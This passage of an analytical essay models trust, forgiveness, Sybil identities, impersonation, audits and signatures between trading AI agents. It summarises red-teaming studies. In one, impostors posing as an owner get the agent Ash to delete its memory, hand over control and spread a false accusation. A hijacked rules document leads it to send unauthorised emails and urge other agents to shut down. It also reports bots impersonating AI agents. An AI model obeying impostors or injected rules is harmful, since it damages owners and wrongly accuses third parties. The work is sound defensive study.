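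Suppose A and B used a deposit in the donation game, and B lost it whenever A recorded a defection. If names were free and every newcomer were welcomed, the deposit would have to be at least c/(1 − α − β), the same as the minimum price of an apology. At α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, that is 1.33. B can't take back a deposit by changing its name, whereas it can refuse to pay for an apology. But somebody still has to decide when B has forfeited the deposit, and Friedman and Resnick favoured entry fees partly because a fee needs no such authority.

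### Many names at once

So far B has used one name at a time, and the price c/δ works because B gives up honest trade on any day it cheats. If B runs several names at once, an extra name need not displace any honest trade. It earns sb − k each time A welcomes it. If names are free, B therefore profits from any level of welcome, and to prevent this a name must cost at least sb. With b = 3 and a welcome for everyone, the minimum price rises from 1 to 3.

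Using many names matters more for some goods than for others. Ten copies of A's price file are worth no more to B than one. But if A gave each new customer an hour of free computing time, B could use ten names to get ten hours.

Sybil identities can also fake the good record that dues are supposed to make hard to get. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this may be happening in ERC-8004, a public registry where AI agents can have identities and receive feedback. The study covers records on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the registry's launch in early 2026 until 13 May, when the registry held more than 173,000 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback.

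Registering a name is easy, and one transaction on Ethereum created 182 of them. Only 3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. Any account except the owner's can review an agent without proving that it has dealt with that agent. At least 98.7 per cent of feedback on each chain had no proof of payment and no link to a task.

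Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing their funding. A new blockchain account needs someone to send it currency for transaction fees. The researchers identified the first account to fund each reviewer, followed the chain of funders back to its source, and grouped reviewers that shared a source. They also linked groups across the three blockchains. They excluded funding by smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) because these may serve many unrelated users.

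| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents that kept any feedback after removal | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
| Median cost of one piece of feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

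Altogether, about 6,000 of some 34,500 rated agents kept any feedback once Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged reviewers.

A shared source of funds doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts. A company might fund accounts for its customers, and the study found platforms that registered agents in bulk, then passed them to separate owners. Still, the largest groups behaved as if automated, moving through long lists of agents and giving the same few scores with the same labels. The method can also miss Sybils, since a careful operator could fund each account from a different source.

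Among Ethereum agents with both flagged and other feedback, the flagged feedback raised the median agent's score by 11 points. But on BNB Smart Chain, it lowered the median score by about 9 points.

Faking a reputation costs almost nothing. The median agent on each chain needed only one top rating to raise its average above 90 out of 100, so the cost was that of submitting one piece of feedback. One rating can also ruin a good reputation, because the registry computes a plain average and accepts enormous numbers, including negative ones. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

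The registry's designers warn in the specification that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybils, and they leave users to choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues found no established system for judging reviewers, so a new user would have little basis for choosing.

If A trusts the raw score, B can start over for the cost of registering a name plus a few cents for good feedback. Since A would treat the new name as a veteran, s is in effect 1, and this price must be at least c/δ to deter cheating. Ignoring the registration cost, A can deter cheating only when cheating saves B less than about 5.5 cents on Ethereum, or 0.27 cents on Base. The median Base agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of faking its score.

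They recommend replacing the average with a median, limiting the combined influence of accounts that share a funder, and tying feedback to real payments. A median would stop one extreme rating from deciding the score, but B could still outvote honest reviewers by adding enough accounts. Proof of payment would offer limited protection, because B's accounts can pay one another and B loses only the transaction fees. Payments to suppliers that A already trusts are harder to fake this way, because B doesn't get the money back.

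## Impersonation and the punishment of the wrong party

An impersonator cheats under somebody else's name, so when A punishes that name, it hurts an innocent party. Impersonation also raises the false alarm rate, α. More false alarms start more quarrels, so A and B need more forgiveness to keep cooperating. But false alarms also make honest work less rewarding for B, which lowers the safe ceiling on forgiveness. The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0 in an endless game, and assumes that strangers impersonate A and B equally often.

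| False alarm rate α | Cooperation rate at g = 1/3 | Forgiveness needed for 91% cooperation | Safe ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

A and B can make up for impersonation by forgiving more until α reaches about 0.15. Beyond that point, 91 per cent cooperation requires more forgiveness than they can safely give. At α = 0.5, the safe limit on forgiveness has fallen to one third, and even at that limit they cooperate only half the time. Once α reaches two thirds, plain tit-for-tat no longer deters cheating.

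To raise α from 0.05 to 0.2, strangers have to spoil about one in six of the days on which B did good work. A stranger that can watch the trade needs fewer forgeries, because it can wait until A and B are cooperating again before it forges another. It can also pose as B to collect the file A meant for B. A then believes it cooperated, while B gets nothing and logs a defection by A.

### Who gains from false blame

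Suppose a third firm, C, sells the same data that A and B exchange. Whenever A or B withholds a file, the other buys a replacement and C earns 1. C can start a quarrel by sending A one junk file under B's name. If A and B each forgive with probability g, and there are no other errors, the quarrel leads to (1 − g)/g retaliations on average, so C earns 9 at g = 0.1, 2 at g = 1/3 and 0.67 at g = 0.6. Forgiveness deters C by making impersonation less profitable, just as strictness deters B by making cheating less profitable.

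The two aims can conflict. If each forgery reduces C's payoff by as much as one withheld file raises it, forgiving half of defections is enough to make forging pointless. If a forgery reduces it by half as much, A and B would have to forgive two thirds of defections, slightly above the ceiling of 0.65 at α = 0.05. C would then still profit from provoking them at any safe level of forgiveness.

Impersonation also gives B an excuse. Suppose that over 100 days strangers send junk under B's name on 15 days, and B cheats on five other days and blames a stranger each time. Three quarters of B's denials are then true. If A accepts three quarters of the denials and forgives a third of the remaining defections, it overlooks five sixths of B's cheating. Each time B cheats, it saves 1 and loses only about 0.4 through retaliation. So B gains by cheating more often, even though A has judged the odds correctly.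 As B cheats more, a smaller share of its denials is true, and A has reason to reject more of them, including honest ones.

### A model of uncertain blame

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with one defender and several potential attackers. Its main application is cyberattacks between states. At most one attacker gets a chance to attack, and it decides whether to do so knowing what the attack would be worth to it. The defender can't see who attacked, or whether anyone did. It sees only a signal, such as the location of the servers involved or the style of the code, and then chooses whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

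Retaliation lowers an attacker's payoff by 1. The defender gets y if it retaliates against the culprit and y − 1 if it retaliates against an innocent party. Since y is below 1, punishing the wrong party is a loss. The defender therefore retaliates against a suspect only if the chance that the suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y.

An attacker strikes if the attack is worth more to it than the increase in its own risk of retaliation. With one attacker and a defender that retaliates after every alarm, this increase is 1 − α − β, the same quantity that limits forgiveness in the donation game. False alarms weaken deterrence because a party that sometimes suffers retaliation even when it hasn't attacked has less to lose by attacking.

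When there are several potential attackers, more attacks by one lead the others to attack more too. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender has more reason to blame North Korea for any given attack and less reason to blame anyone else. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often.

Retaliating on weak evidence can invite attacks. If a defender regularly blames the same suspect, others can attack and expect the defender to retaliate against that suspect instead. Wolitzky told MIT News that a reflex of retaliating against Russia and China "gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks." The danger comes from singling out particular suspects; in the model, a defender that becomes more willing to retaliate against every suspect faces fewer attacks overall.

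An attacker can also create misleading evidence, called a false flag. Baliga and colleagues model this by adding an attacker that can imitate the others. It prefers to imitate those that attack often and those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender will readily believe they are guilty. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. By the same logic, if C wants to start a quarrel, it should pose as the partner whose export job crashes most often.

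### When better evidence backfires

Better evidence doesn't always reduce attacks, because attackers adjust to what the defender can see. Baliga and colleagues work out which improvements are safe.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer false alarms | Never increases them |
| Detecting more attacks, with the new ones always traced to the culprit | Never increases them |
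| Detecting more attacks, without changing how well the defender identifies culprits | Never increases them |
| Missing an attack that the defender would have noticed but not traced confidently enough to punish the culprit | Never increases them |
| Detecting more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify | Can increase them |
| Refining evidence that was already strong enough to trigger retaliation | Can increase them |

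A defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting one it can't trace, because the untraceable attack makes its other evidence harder to interpret. In a hypothetical example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Of those it detects, all the Israeli attacks look Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks look Israeli and half look Saudi.

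Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi could now have come from either country, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. No longer deterred, Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so Iran can no longer be sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli either. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

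Refining good evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. In a second example, the United States gets an alarm after three quarters of North Korean attacks and a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. The United States then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and finds it in a quarter of the attacks. An alarm without the snippet now seems more likely to be false than an alarm did before the discovery. The United States retaliates after only a third of alarms without the snippet, compared with two thirds of alarms before the discovery, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

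In both examples, the defender decides what to do after seeing the evidence. Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker strikes more often if the defender can instead commit to a policy in advance. The best policy can be harsher after some signals and more lenient after others. In a further example, a defender without a fixed policy retaliates half the time, whether the signal is clear or equally likely with or without an attack. With a fixed policy, it retaliates three quarters of the time after the clear signal and never after the uninformative one. A's owner could similarly program A to forgive little when the evidence points clearly to B and more when it could point to someone else.

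Adding a milder punishment as a compromise can weaken deterrence, because a defender that is unsure may be tempted to use it where it would otherwise have used a harsher one. In the model, adding a more damaging form of retaliation never increases attacks, but the model leaves out some of the dangers of harsher retaliation, such as making the use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

A defender may also deter attacks by advertising its strength. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can send noisy signals about its capacity to retaliate. In some equilibria, these signals deter the attacker even though the defender can't reliably tell who attacked.

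### Why trading partners are not defenders

The model by Baliga and colleagues covers B's temptation to blame its own attacks on an impersonator, but leaves out C's reason for starting a quarrel between A and B. In the model, attackers neither gain nor lose when the defender retaliates against somebody else. C gains when A retaliates against B, and can gain more if A is stricter. The finding that a more aggressive defender suffers fewer attacks therefore doesn't carry over to A and B.

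Because of their relationship, A and B also each have more to lose than the model's defender. The defender loses a fixed amount for punishing an innocent party, which never retaliates. If A wrongly withholds a file from B, B can withhold one in return, and the loss depends on how long they keep retaliating. The defender also has no joint project with the attackers, so the model includes no separate loss for a broken relationship.

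Baliga and colleagues suggest extending the model so that everyone can both attack and be attacked. A wrongly punished party might then not know who had struck it and so might not retaliate, which could keep a conflict from spreading. B, however, usually knows which partner failed to send a file, though not why.

### False owners and false accusations

Language-model agents have trouble with the more basic task of identifying who is speaking to them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave agents accounts on Discord, a chat service where users can change their display names but keep a permanent user ID. One agent, Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5, had refused suspicious requests from a researcher who wasn't its owner. The researcher then took the owner's display name and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the researcher's user ID hadn't changed and refused.

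The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner based on the name and tone. It followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher change its name and reassign administrative control. The new channel acted as an identity reset as well as an impersonation, because Ash's suspicions didn't carry over from the old conversation.

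Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in any channel. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also uses email and other services may have no single ID to check.

An impostor can also use an agent to spread false blame. After the main two-week study, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a named person was planning violence and asked it to warn as many people and agents as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients asked the researchers about the message.

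The idea for this test came from a more encouraging incident. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, had each received a similar request from the same researcher. Doug warned Mira that it looked like manipulation, and they agreed to be more cautious. Such warnings could let agents learn from each other's bad experiences, much as communication restores deterrence in a large market. But a false warning spreads just as easily, and every agent that believes it may punish the wrong party.

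In another test, Doug and Mira received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly refused to believe it. They then asked the owner's Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, but anyone who had stolen the account would have confirmed this too. They also treated each other's agreement as support, although both were relying on the same account. They rejected every other kind of proof the sender offered, including a photograph, so a real owner who had lost access would have had no way to convince them.

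Agents may refuse to impersonate others and still fall for impersonation. One agent in the study declined to send an email with a forged sender address, even after the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Several researchers failed to pass as an agent's owner before one succeeded. These are individual cases, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

### Bots that borrow an agent's name

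Impostors also use the names of well-known agents on ordinary websites. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software claiming to be a popular consumer AI agent. The software was trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, which is known as credential stuffing. It made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

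If the marketplace had judged the agent by what visitors did under its name, it would have blocked the agent's real users. Attackers who use false flags to shift blame, as in the model, choose a name that already looks guilty. These bots presumably chose a name that the marketplace was likely to let in, so having a good reputation can also lead to an agent being blamed for what impostors do.

The share of requests made under false names varies widely. DataDome, another company that sells bot protection, counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's web-crawling agent. But even for PerplexityBot, the agent with the highest rate of impersonation, fewer than 2.4 per cent of requests were fraudulent. By contrast, *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake* (Forrester, 2026) reports on a single new website, which may have had too few genuine visitors to bring that share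 down. An agent therefore can't base its forgiveness level on an impersonation rate from somebody else's network.

One operator can also damage the reputations of many bots at once. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a scanner that posed as 32 AI bots, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, while searching websites for private keys and passwords. A site that kept a separate record for each name would wrongly list all 32 bots as offenders.

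Genuine agents also sometimes hide their identity. Pogorelec describes an agent that posed as an ordinary desktop browser on a telephone company's site, where it signed in, reviewed bills and added devices to shopping carts. A browser update exposed it, because its traffic switched almost completely to the new version within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its machines together, while the company's customers took about two weeks. The company judged the agent harmless and let it continue under monitoring.

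Cequence recommends judging visitors by their behaviour instead of the name they give. This works against credential stuffing because a visitor that only ever tries to sign in, and fails every time, is clearly malicious, and the site doesn't need to know who is responsible. A junk file is harder for A to judge, since a dishonest B, an unlucky B and an impostor could all send the same one.

### What a signature proves

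A can use a digital signature to check whether a file came from somebody who controls B's key. B keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. B uses the private key to compute a signature from the contents of the file, and A uses the public key to check the signature. If someone without the private key writes a different file, or changes a single number in B's, the check fails.

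How much this helps depends on what A does with unsigned files. If A ignores them and checks only whether a good signed file arrived from B that day, a stranger's junk has no effect. B can't blame a stranger for the junk either, because it still had to send A a signed file. If impersonation had raised α to 0.2 and nothing else had changed, this rule would bring it back to 0.05. At g = 1/3, cooperation would rise from 71 to 91 per cent, and the ceiling would return from 0.58 to 0.65.

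If A instead retaliated only against signed junk, B could cheat by sending unsigned junk and disowning it. The missing signature would clear B, as the missing snippet of code helped to clear North Korea. A can avoid this because cooperation in the donation game is an action that B can sign, whereas the victim of a cyberattack can't expect the culprit to sign the attack.

The signed text should also include the date and the recipient. Otherwise a stranger could resend a file that B signed a month ago as today's, and the signature would still be valid. Even with signatures, a stranger who can block messages could stop B's file from arriving, and A would log a defection by B.

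A missing signature is strong evidence only if A knows that the sender normally signs. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, found no verified identity in 97.7 per cent of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026. If A treated every unsigned newcomer as an impostor, it would turn away nearly all the honest ones.

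A valid signature also does not prove that B still controls its key. A thief who copies the key can produce signatures identical to B's own. A dishonest B that can no longer claim somebody used its name can therefore claim that somebody stole its key. If A holds B responsible for everything signed with the key, B has a reason to guard it and the excuse no longer helps, but A will punish an honest B for a thief's actions if the key really was stolen.

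After a theft, B needs to cancel the old key and tell A which new one to trust. A can't rely on a message signed with the old key, since the thief could send that too. Doug and Mira had the same problem when they asked whoever was using a possibly stolen account to confirm their identity through it. The firms need to agree beforehand on a separate way to confirm a key change, such as a call between named employees.

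Sometimes the key is safe but somebody else controls the agent that uses it. A researcher in *Agents of Chaos* persuaded the agent Ash to follow a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. By adding to the document later, the researcher got Ash to remove people from a chat server, send unauthorised emails and try to make other agents shut down. If Ash had signed its emails, the signatures would have been valid. Retaliating against a hijacked agent gives its owner a reason to regain control, but does little to deter the hijacker, who loses nothing when the owner's trade stops.

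An agent can also exceed its owner's instructions without any outsider taking control. B's agent might sign an order that its firm never allowed it to place. The signature would show which key approved the order, but not whether the agent had the authority to do so. In a survey by Cequence and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, 94 per cent of enterprises trusted that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent enforced such limits. A could ask for a statement, signed by B's owner, of what the agent may do and until when. A could then refuse an order outside those limits before anyone had to decide whom to blame for it.

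## When checking is worth its cost

Before A reacts to a bad file, it can often find out what happened. It could ask a shipping company about a few of the delivery times, or ask B's firm whether the export job ran. But checks take time and money, and A may already be fairly sure of the answer.

Suppose A has just logged a defection by B. Let π be the chance that B is innocent, F the amount A loses by forgiving a cheat, and W the amount it loses by punishing an innocent partner. If A forgives, its expected loss is (1 − π)F. If it punishes, its expected loss is πW. A check that always finds the truth avoids both mistakes at a cost of v, so A should check when

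v < (1 − π)F and v < πW.

Otherwise A should forgive or punish, whichever has the lower expected loss.

In the running example, F might be 4. After forgiving a cheat, A loses 1 by making another file and 3 by receiving another worthless file instead of a good one. W might be 10 if A loses five rounds of cooperation, worth 2 each, by punishing an innocent B. Checking is then worth up to 2 when π = 0.5, but only 0.2 when π = 0.95. It is worth the most, about 2.86, when π is about 0.29, because forgiving and punishing then have the same expected loss.

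### How likely the partner is to be innocent

A can estimate π with Bayes' rule, which compares how often each explanation would produce the same log entry. Let h be the share of days on which B cheats. An honest day produces a logged defection with probability α, the false alarm rate. A day of cheating produces one with probability 1 − β, where β is the missed defection rate. Therefore

π = α(1 − h)/[α(1 − h) + (1 − β)h].

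The table uses α = 0.05, β = 0.2, F = 4 and W = 10.

| Share of days on which B cheats, h | Chance that B is innocent, π | Expected loss from forgiving | Expected loss from punishing | Most that a check is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.56 | 8.61 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 1.83 | 5.43 | 1.83 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 2.56 | 3.60 | 2.56 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 3.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 3.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

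Checking is most useful when a partner is moderately honest. If B cheats on one day in 100, most logged defections are false alarms, so A can forgive them without checking. If B cheats every other day, A can punish without checking.

π rises when innocent explanations become more common. If strangers impersonate B often enough to raise α to 0.2, a partner that cheats on 5 per cent of days is innocent in 83 per cent of suspicious cases instead of 54 per cent. The most A should give up for a check then falls from 1.83 to 0.70. Crashes of B's export job have a similar effect.

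A second logged defection can change the best response. Suppose that 95 per cent of A's partners are always honest and 5 per cent always cheat, with the same error rates as in the table. After one logged defection, the chance that the partner is honest is 54 per cent. After two in a row, it is 7 per cent if false alarms are independent. If each check costs 1, A should check after the first defection but punish after the second.

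Real checks are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a check misses 13 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent partners. At π = 0.5, these errors reduce the check's value from 2 to 1.64. At π = 0.95, A shouldn't use the check even if it is free. Nearly all the partners tested are innocent, so acting on the results would have an expected loss of 0.216, compared with 0.20 for forgiving everyone.

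### Audits without suspicion

This rule treats B's behaviour as fixed, so it may not deter cheating. If a check costs more than 2.86, A never checks, and it forgives every defection as long as B cheats on fewer than about 13 per cent of days, so B can cheat that often and lose nothing. Forged evidence is also a problem, because a convincing forgery gives A no reason to check.

A can address both problems by auditing files at random, including files that look good. Suppose forged evidence always passes unless A audits the file. By forging, B saves the cost of the work, c, but pays f for the forgery. If A audits a share q of files and B loses L when an audit catches it, forging doesn't pay as long as qL is at least c − f. The audit rate must therefore satisfy

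q ≥ (c − f)/L.

With c = 1, f = 0.1 and L = 20 (the value to B of ten rounds of mutual cooperation), auditing 4.5 per cent of files is enough.

This result holds only if B cannot escape the loss. If a new name costs 0.5 and restores B's full standing, L is only 0.5. The formula then gives an audit rate of 180 per cent, so B would profit from forging even if A audited every file. The next table shows the lowest sufficient audit rate for several values of L and the cost of maintaining it when each audit costs 2.

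| What a caught cheat loses, L | Lowest audit rate | Audit cost per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | None is enough | – |
| 1 | 90% | 1.80 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1.20 |
| 5 | 18% | 0.36 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 0.09 |

At L = 1, audits use up nearly all of the 2 points that A earns from a round of cooperation. Newcomer dues help a little. If A helps only two thirds of strangers and a name takes 0.5 points to acquire, L rises to 1.5. A reliable identity check helps much more, because B then stands to lose the whole relationship. Raising L from 1 to 20 saves A 1.71 points a round in audits, so over ten rounds A could spend up to 17 points on the identity check and still come out ahead.

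Where nobody can verify B's identity, a deposit can raise L instead. Suppose a new name costs 0.5, locking up a deposit costs 3 per cent of its value per round, and each audit costs 2. The combined cost of the deposit and audits is lowest, at 0.45 a round, when the deposit is about 7.2 and the audit rate is 12 per cent. That is five times the cost of auditing a partner that can't change its name.

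A should audit more often when B has more to gain from forging. At L = 20, the minimum audit rate rises from 4.5 to 24.5 per cent on a day when honest work costs B 5 instead of 1. A should also wait until it has received the files before choosing which to audit. If B can predict which files A will audit, it will do honest work on those and forge the rest.

Rare audits with heavy penalties can harm honest partners. If A audits 4.5 per cent of files and an audit wrongly accuses an honest partner 2 per cent of the time, the partner has about a 9 per cent chance of at least one false accusation over 100 rounds. That is a large risk if a single accusation ends the relationship. Requiring a second audit to confirm the first would reduce the risk to about 0.2 per cent, if the two audits err independently.

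Once audits have made B always honest, they find nothing, so A would save money by skipping the next one. But if B expects A to skip audits, B will start forging. Economists have studied this problem in repeated games where players must pay to see each other's moves. Perret and colleagues cite proofs that cooperation can still be an equilibrium in such games under certain conditions, for example if the players can communicate or receive a random signal. Communication might help if B put a random code in each file and sometimes asked A to repeat it, which A could do only if it had looked at the file. A's owner could also program A to audit at a fixed rate.

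### Trust as less checking

Many people check less once a partner has earned their trust. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, asked whether this habit could survive among players who exploit it. Perret and colleagues later extended the model to other games and added errors.

In both papers, a player must pay a monitoring cost, ε, to learn whether its partner cooperated. Tit-for-tat pays this cost every round. The trusting strategy, TUC, starts by playing tit-for-tat and keeps a score equal to its partner's cooperations minus its defections. Once the score reaches a trust threshold, θ, TUC cooperates every round and checks only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, TUC returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

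An exploiting strategy, TUD, cooperates until its partner trusts it and then always defects. In a game of r rounds, the average number of rounds in which TUD exploits TUC is

n = [1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)]/p.

When the two meet, their average payoffs per round are

TUC: [θ(R − ε) + nS + (r − θ − n)(P − ε)]/r

TUD: [θ(R − ε) + nT + (r − θ − n)P]/r.

The three terms cover the rounds before TUC trusts its partner, the rounds in which TUD exploits it, and the rounds after TUC finds out. Monitoring also reduces TUD's payoff in the opening phase.

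The next table applies these formulas to the main case in the 2020 paper, a 50-round donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where ε = 0.25 and θ = 3. When p = 1, TUC checks every round, like tit-for-tat.

| Chance of checking after trust, p | Rounds exploited, n | TUD's payoff against TUC | Payoff of TUC with its own kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
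| 0.10 | 9.9 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 21.3 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 30.7 | 1.27 | 0.98 |

Checking a quarter of the time removes most of the monitoring cost and still limits exploitation to about four rounds. Checking less often saves little more. When the probability of checking, p, is below about 0.035, TUD earns more from a TUC player than two TUC players earn from each other, so a few exploiters can invade.

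At p = 0.25, TUC loses 4 points to exploitation and then another 10.75 to monitoring a partner it has already caught cheating. An agent that could stop trading would avoid most of that loss.

### When trust spreads

Han and colleagues let these two strategies compete with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and permanent defection in a population of 100. When monitoring was free, both tit-for-tat and TUC did well. As the cost of monitoring rose, tit-for-tat quickly declined, and TUC was the most common strategy up to a cost of about 0.3. At high monitoring costs, permanent defectors were the most common, but there was still more cooperation than in populations without the two trust-based strategies.

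Trust could also reduce cooperation. When monitoring took few resources but TUC rarely checked its partners, TUD did well by exploiting TUC. Without the trust-based strategies, tit-for-tat would have kept checking and prevented this exploitation.

The stakes mattered too. In games averaging 20 rounds, TUC did best at moderate stakes. When Han and colleagues made the payoffs 1,000 times larger, TUC almost disappeared and TUD became by far the most common strategy. TUC could succeed at higher stakes in longer games, because the gains from many rounds of cooperation made up for a few rounds of exploitation. B's good record on small orders is therefore a poor reason for A to check a very large order less carefully.

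In the model, a TUD player knows exactly when its partner will begin to trust it. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for TUC, and suggest that players avoid revealing information that could help others work out their threshold.

Occasional checking also acts as forgiveness, because a TUC player overlooks any accident in a round it doesn't check. If a trusted partner defects by mistake 5 per cent of the time, a TUC player with p = 0.25 discovers a mistake about once in 80 rounds, compared with once in 20 for a tit-for-tat player. Perret and colleagues found that TUC became less common as errors increased but was still fairly common at an error rate of 5 per cent. Adding trust-based strategies raised cooperation at every error rate up to 10 per cent, and the increase in the prisoner's dilemma was largest at 2 to 3 per cent.

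Perret and colleagues also tried a much more trusting version, with p = 0.04. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in two games where the temptation to defect is weaker. One was the stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating if its partner does. When monitoring was costly but nobody made errors, trust barely increased cooperation in that game, because unconditional cooperators could do well without monitoring.

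The list of strategies leaves out a cheat that defects until TUC checks, accepts one round of retaliation, and then cooperates. With b = 2, c = 1 and p = 0.25, it would save 1 in each of about four rounds and then lose 2, for a net gain of 2. In a long game, this cheat comes out ahead whenever p is below c/b, which is one half here. So if TUC's only punishment is one withheld file, the share of rounds it leaves unchecked must stay below 1 − c/b, which is also the safe ceiling on forgiveness. To check less often, an agent has to impose a larger loss on the cheats it finds.

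A TUC player also never regains trust in a partner after finding a defection, even an accidental one. Perret and colleagues note that letting partners rebuild trust might sustain cooperation for longer but could also help exploiters. An exploiter would first have to cooperate long enough to earn the trust back.

Some evidence suggests that people check in a similar way. Perret and colleagues describe an experiment with a repeated investment game in which investors had to pay to learn what their partners had done. Investors checked less often when the information cost more, and less often in later rounds.

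### Checking who is responsible

In the models, every check uses resources, but real checks also differ in what they can establish. Signed requests are among the simplest checks. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a standard way for AI agents to sign their requests to websites. An agent publishes its public keys at a web address, which also serves as the agent's name. A website fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then recognise the agent on later visits.

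The signature ties a request to that address, but it doesn't identify who runs the agent. Meunier and Major state that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. Their protocol is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, so it does little to raise L.

Checking signatures takes some processing for each request and adds a delay whenever the website has to fetch a key. A busy website can check one signature and then issue a temporary pass, but someone could steal the pass. The protocol also has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The owner can remove it from the published list, but websites may keep accepting it until their stored copies expire. In the draft's example, a website may keep its copy for a day.

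To raise L, a check has to connect the agent to somebody who can't easily start again. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that several organisations are working on this, including GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, and FIDO, an industry group known for its sign-in standards. A legal identity is harder for a company to replace than a web address. The company could still set up another company, though, so A might also want to know how long B's firm has existed.

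An agent whose owner is known may still lack permission for what it is trying to do. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises organisations to check the operator's signature, confirm that the customer's permission covers the exact action, and apply their own limits. These might include a spending cap or a request for fresh confirmation before anything irreversible.

Loosemore expects many agents to arrive with no evidence of identity. An agent that works inside a customer's own browser or app may look exactly like the customer. Limits on the action still help, because they reduce what A can lose by trusting the wrong party. If a cap lowers F from 4 to 2, then at π = 0.5 the expected loss from forgiving falls from 2 to 1, and A has less need to check.

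Identity checks can expose more than A needs to know. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), a traveller's agent looks for a flight that suits the traveller's medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services could link the agent's activities to one person, they could learn what that person did and why. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

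Deposits could also make ratings harder to fake. The ERC-8004 registry doesn't require reviewers to put up any money. Xiong and colleagues recommend making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it. For example, they suggest a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their feedback.

### Checking the work itself

An identity check doesn't show whether B's file is any good. The most direct test is to compare part of it with an independent source. If a share σ of the entries are wrong and A checks k of them at random, it finds at least one error with probability

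1 − (1 − σ)^k.

If half the delivery times in an old file are wrong, checking five gives A a 97 per cent chance of noticing. If only a tenth are wrong, checking five gives A a 41 per cent chance, and A must check 29 to reach 95 per cent. A small sample is therefore much more likely to expose a partner that skips most of the work than one that skips a little of it.

Some work has no independent source to compare it with. Suppose A pays B for a long analysis by a particular language model. B could save money by secretly running a cheaper model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to catch this by running the work again.

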